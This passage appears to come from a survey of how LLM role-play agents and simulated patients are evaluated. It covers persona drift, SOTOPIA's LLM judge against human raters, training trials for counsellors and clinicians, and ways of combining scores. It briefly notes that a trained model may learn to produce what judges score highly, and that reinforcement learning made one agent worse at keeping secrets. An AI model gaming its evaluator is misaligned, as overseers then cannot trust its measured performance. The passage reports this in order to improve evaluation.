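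The size of the gain in depth is also uncertain. Replies with a role were longer, and when the researchers compared only Qwen replies of similar length, the gain shrank from 0.97 to 0.46. The judge was also a Qwen model. When three judges from other companies rescored 200 pairs of replies by the largest Qwen model, their scores also showed gains, though the gain was only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The original judge's scores showed a gain of 0.35 on those 200 pairs, compared with 0.96 for the largest Qwen model on the full benchmark. That gap is too large to be chance, so the 200 pairs were probably not typical.

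The abstract's claim that a role "increases unsupported real-world specificity through persona-induced elaboration" is stronger than the scores support. Five of the eight models did get significantly worse at avoiding unsupported specifics, but by no more than 0.12 points. Two showed no significant change, and GPT-5.4 improved slightly. On the paper's percentage scale, the changes range from −2.45 to +0.91. The decline in the Qwen models disappeared after an adjustment for length, which fits the abstract's reference to elaboration, but users who receive the longer replies still receive the extra claims. In direct comparisons, available for six models, the judge preferred the reply with the role on this quality only 22% to 36% of the time.

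The comparison is strict only in the first turn, when the two prompts differ only in the role. After that, the simulated user reads different replies and may ask different questions. If the cardiologist's guideline mentions kidney function, the user might ask about adjusting doses, and the next reply may seem more expert because the question demands expertise. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that later differences reflect the whole conversation, not just the role. Conversations averaged nearly five turns, so most replies came after the first.

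### Instructions and character over a hundred rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured how character fidelity and instruction-following change over more than 100 rounds. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, and also answered without a persona. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and made practical requests in others, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut off each conversation at ten points, from before the first round to the end, and asked the same test questions at each point.

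Character fidelity declined in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user made practical requests. The characters also followed instructions less well overall than the same models without a persona, a difference in the same direction as Ji and colleagues' result. In the interviews, the quality of the characters' answers to general instructions gradually approached that of the models without a persona. Results on a stricter test of exact constraints showed no such steady recovery.

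Where the gap did close, it was probably because the model was falling out of character. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters' replies from the plain model's had fallen by 41%. An evaluator who tracked only instruction-following might record the smaller gap as an improvement. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a Socratic tutor who is supposed to ask questions but gradually starts giving answers. The answers may be correct, but the student no longer gets the lesson the designer intended.

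Larger models lost less of the character, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one commercial model, still showed significant losses. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier. The user's lines were fixed in advance, and the conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats. The results are a good reason to test a tutor over a full lesson, but they don't show how fast a current model would lose its role with a real student.

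### Social goals that a judge must infer

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) tests agents on goals that no fixed rule can score. Two agents each receive a character and a private goal. For example, one hopes to sell an antique chair for $90, while the other hopes to buy it for $80. They have up to 20 turns to talk, gesture, act or leave. GPT-4 then rates each agent on seven dimensions. One is goal completion, which rates how far the agent achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. The others are believability, relationships, new knowledge, keeping secrets, social rules and material benefit.

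The researchers also had people rate 200 of these episodes. GPT-4's ratings of goal completion correlated at 0.71 with the average human rating when models played the characters, and at 0.78 when people did. The correlations were lower on every other dimension. For believability they were 0.45 with models as players and 0.27 with people, and for keeping secrets 0.22 with models. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it more often gave the higher score. GPT-4 was therefore a reasonable substitute for human raters on goal completion, but a poor one on several other dimensions.

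SOTOPIA also shows why believability can't replace a measure of success. On 20 hard tasks, GPT-4 playing with people scored 9.25 for believability, and people playing with each other scored 9.10. For goal completion, GPT-4 scored 4.85, against 6.15 for people, partly because it bargained poorly. As a buyer, it sometimes opened by offering its target price, so any further haggling took it over that target. People tended to open lower. The researchers had chosen these tasks because they were difficult for GPT-4, so the gap on ordinary tasks is probably smaller.

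In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly for goal completion. GPT-4 and human raters then both rated the results on hard tasks.

| Agent | Goal completion rated by GPT-4 | Goal completion rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral model | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

GPT-4 rated the small model as having almost caught up, but human raters still placed it nearly a full point behind. The training did help, since human raters also saw improvement over the original Mistral model, but GPT-4 overestimated how much.

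Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a judge's written feedback, and it scored 0.470 on SOTOPIA's hard tasks, compared with 0.300 for GPT-5.4. Human raters need to confirm this lead, because the trained model may have learned to produce what judges score highly. Using more judges only partly solves this problem. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), three LLM judges gave different scores but ranked two training methods in the same order. However, nobody had checked two of those judges against human raters on SOTOPIA.

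Other researchers have changed the scoring. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) links episodes into long chains. It reports a problem that the original study probably missed, and adds a checklist on which the judge marks each item 0 or 1.

Games offer another check on the judge because their results are known. In SocialGym, SOTOPIA-style ratings agreed with the game's result in 92.5% of comparisons between players. However, a game's transcript often makes clear who won, and it is harder to judge whether Mia has really agreed to the trip or is only being polite.

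### What trainees learn

For a simulated patient, client or student, the most useful result is what the trainee can do afterwards. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review of randomised trials, sorts outcomes into four levels:

1. trainees' satisfaction and confidence
2. knowledge and skills
3. behaviour in real practice
4. patients' health

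Most studies of simulated patients do not go beyond the first level, and some measure only realism. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients*, found 23 studies that had evaluated such patients in use. Most of these concentrated on users' experience, while only five measured learning objectively and only three used validated tools. All the studies in the review were nevertheless positive about the technology.

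Newer work often has the same gap. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) uses expert ratings, a Turing test and language comparisons, which all assess quality or realism. *Feasibility of Large Language Model–Based Standardized Virtual Patients* bases its favourable conclusion for dentistry on authentic replies and student satisfaction. The *PATIENT-Ψ* paper (2024), which presents a simulated patient for training therapists, states that all its training effects are improvements participants perceived, and that measuring skill would need longer controlled trials.

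*Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* reports a comparison in which 20 medical students and ten other volunteers questioned both AI patients and people playing patients, without knowing which was which. In most areas, they gathered at least as much information from the AI patients as from the people. But a checklist of what students find out doesn't necessarily measure learning, since a talkative patient like the bus driver would do very well on it.

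Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, measured skills directly. They randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with simulated patients, with or without AI feedback on their replies. Experienced counsellors had helped to design and check the simulated patients. A language model scored the novices' skills before and after the practice.

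| Skill | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting back what the patient said, and asking questions | No significant change | Improved (0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations) |
| Empathy | Fell by 0.52 | Rose by 0.23, not significant |
| Avoiding unsuitable suggestions | Improved by 0.39 | Improved by 0.28, not significant |

Louie and colleagues attribute the mixed results to how the patients reacted. The patients were consistently sceptical of suggestions, and the counsellors learned to make fewer of them. But the patients responded in much the same way to empathetic and unempathetic remarks, so counsellors without feedback had little reason to keep showing empathy. This is the researchers' interpretation of the results, not the finding of a separate experiment, but it gives designers a specific behaviour to test. A patient for empathy training should open up when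 the counsellor shows empathy and hold back otherwise.

The randomised comparison is good evidence that the feedback helped with empathy, since the groups ended 0.72 standard deviations apart on that measure. It is weaker evidence that practice alone does harm. Every participant practised, so tiredness during the 75-minute session could also have reduced empathy. The study also doesn't show how the counsellors would treat real clients weeks later.

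The result is also relevant to the history-taking course described earlier, which combined an AI patient with automated feedback. To measure what the patient contributes, an evaluator needs to compare a group that practises without feedback with one that doesn't practise at all.

Other trials show that simulators can teach. Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, report that training improved clinicians' communication about serious illness in their earlier randomised trial. They now use an automated assessor to score three communication skills, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.76. This makes larger studies feasible, but it again relies on a judge to infer success. Dang and colleagues' small trial, described earlier, used a later examination instead.

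### Combining the scores

Suppose a medical school tests three simulated patients and scores each out of 100 for character fidelity, human-likeness and how much students learn. The charming patient, a bus driver, tells everyone everything. The plain patient is a little stiff but gets students to ask good questions. The drill patient teaches questioning even better, but he contradicts his own case record and sounds mechanical.

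| | Charming | Plain | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character fidelity | 95 | 70 | 30 |
| Human-likeness | 95 | 65 | 40 |
| Learning | 20 | 65 | 95 |
| Simple average | **70** | 67 | 55 |
| Average with learning counted twice | 58 | **66** | 65 |
| Average with learning counted three times | 50 | 66 | **71** |

The charming patient ranks first on a simple average, although students learn almost nothing from him. The plain patient ranks first if learning counts twice, and the drill patient ranks first if it counts three times. A team could defend any of these weightings, and if it picks one after seeing the scores, it can make any of the three patients win.

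Weighting lets strength in one quality make up for weakness in another, but here sounding human can't compensate for failing to teach. Minimum thresholds prevent this trade-off. If the school requires at least 50 for character fidelity and 60 for learning, only the plain patient qualifies. If several patients qualify, the school can choose the one that teaches best, or the cheapest.

Like the simple average, SOTOPIA's overall score lets a gain on one dimension offset a loss on another. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes the score as the plain mean of the seven dimensions, even though secrets are scored from −10 to 0 and knowledge from 0 to 10. An agent that loses 5 points by leaking a secret can therefore regain them by learning something new. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning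 raised their model's SOTOPIA score from 0.277 to 0.423 but made it worse at keeping secrets. For an agent that handles confidential information, secrecy should be a minimum requirement.

Zhong and colleagues built a threshold into their training reward for questions with known answers. In its simplest form, the reward is

correctness + (1 − α) × format, paid only if α × correctness > β

Here α sets the balance between correctness and format, and β is the minimum correctness a reply needs to receive any reward, so the model can't be rewarded for format alone. Evaluators can apply the same idea to role-play by counting charm only if an agent meets the minimum for its task.

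Thresholds have drawbacks too. A patient who scores 59 for learning fails and one who scores 60 passes, though students would notice no difference. The school also has to justify the minimum. For learning, it could use the average result of students who practise with actors or with whatever the new patient would replace.

The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, is a compromise. A very low score lowers it more than it lowers an ordinary average. The geometric mean is 57 for the charming patient, 67 for the plain one and 48 for the drill patient. High scores can still partly offset a low one, so anything essential still needs a minimum score.

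Measurement error matters most when a score is near a threshold. If the plain patient's 65 for learning comes from about 40 students, the margin of error might be 8 points, and his true score could be below the required 60. The school could test more students before adopting him, or accept him for now if students would otherwise get no practice.
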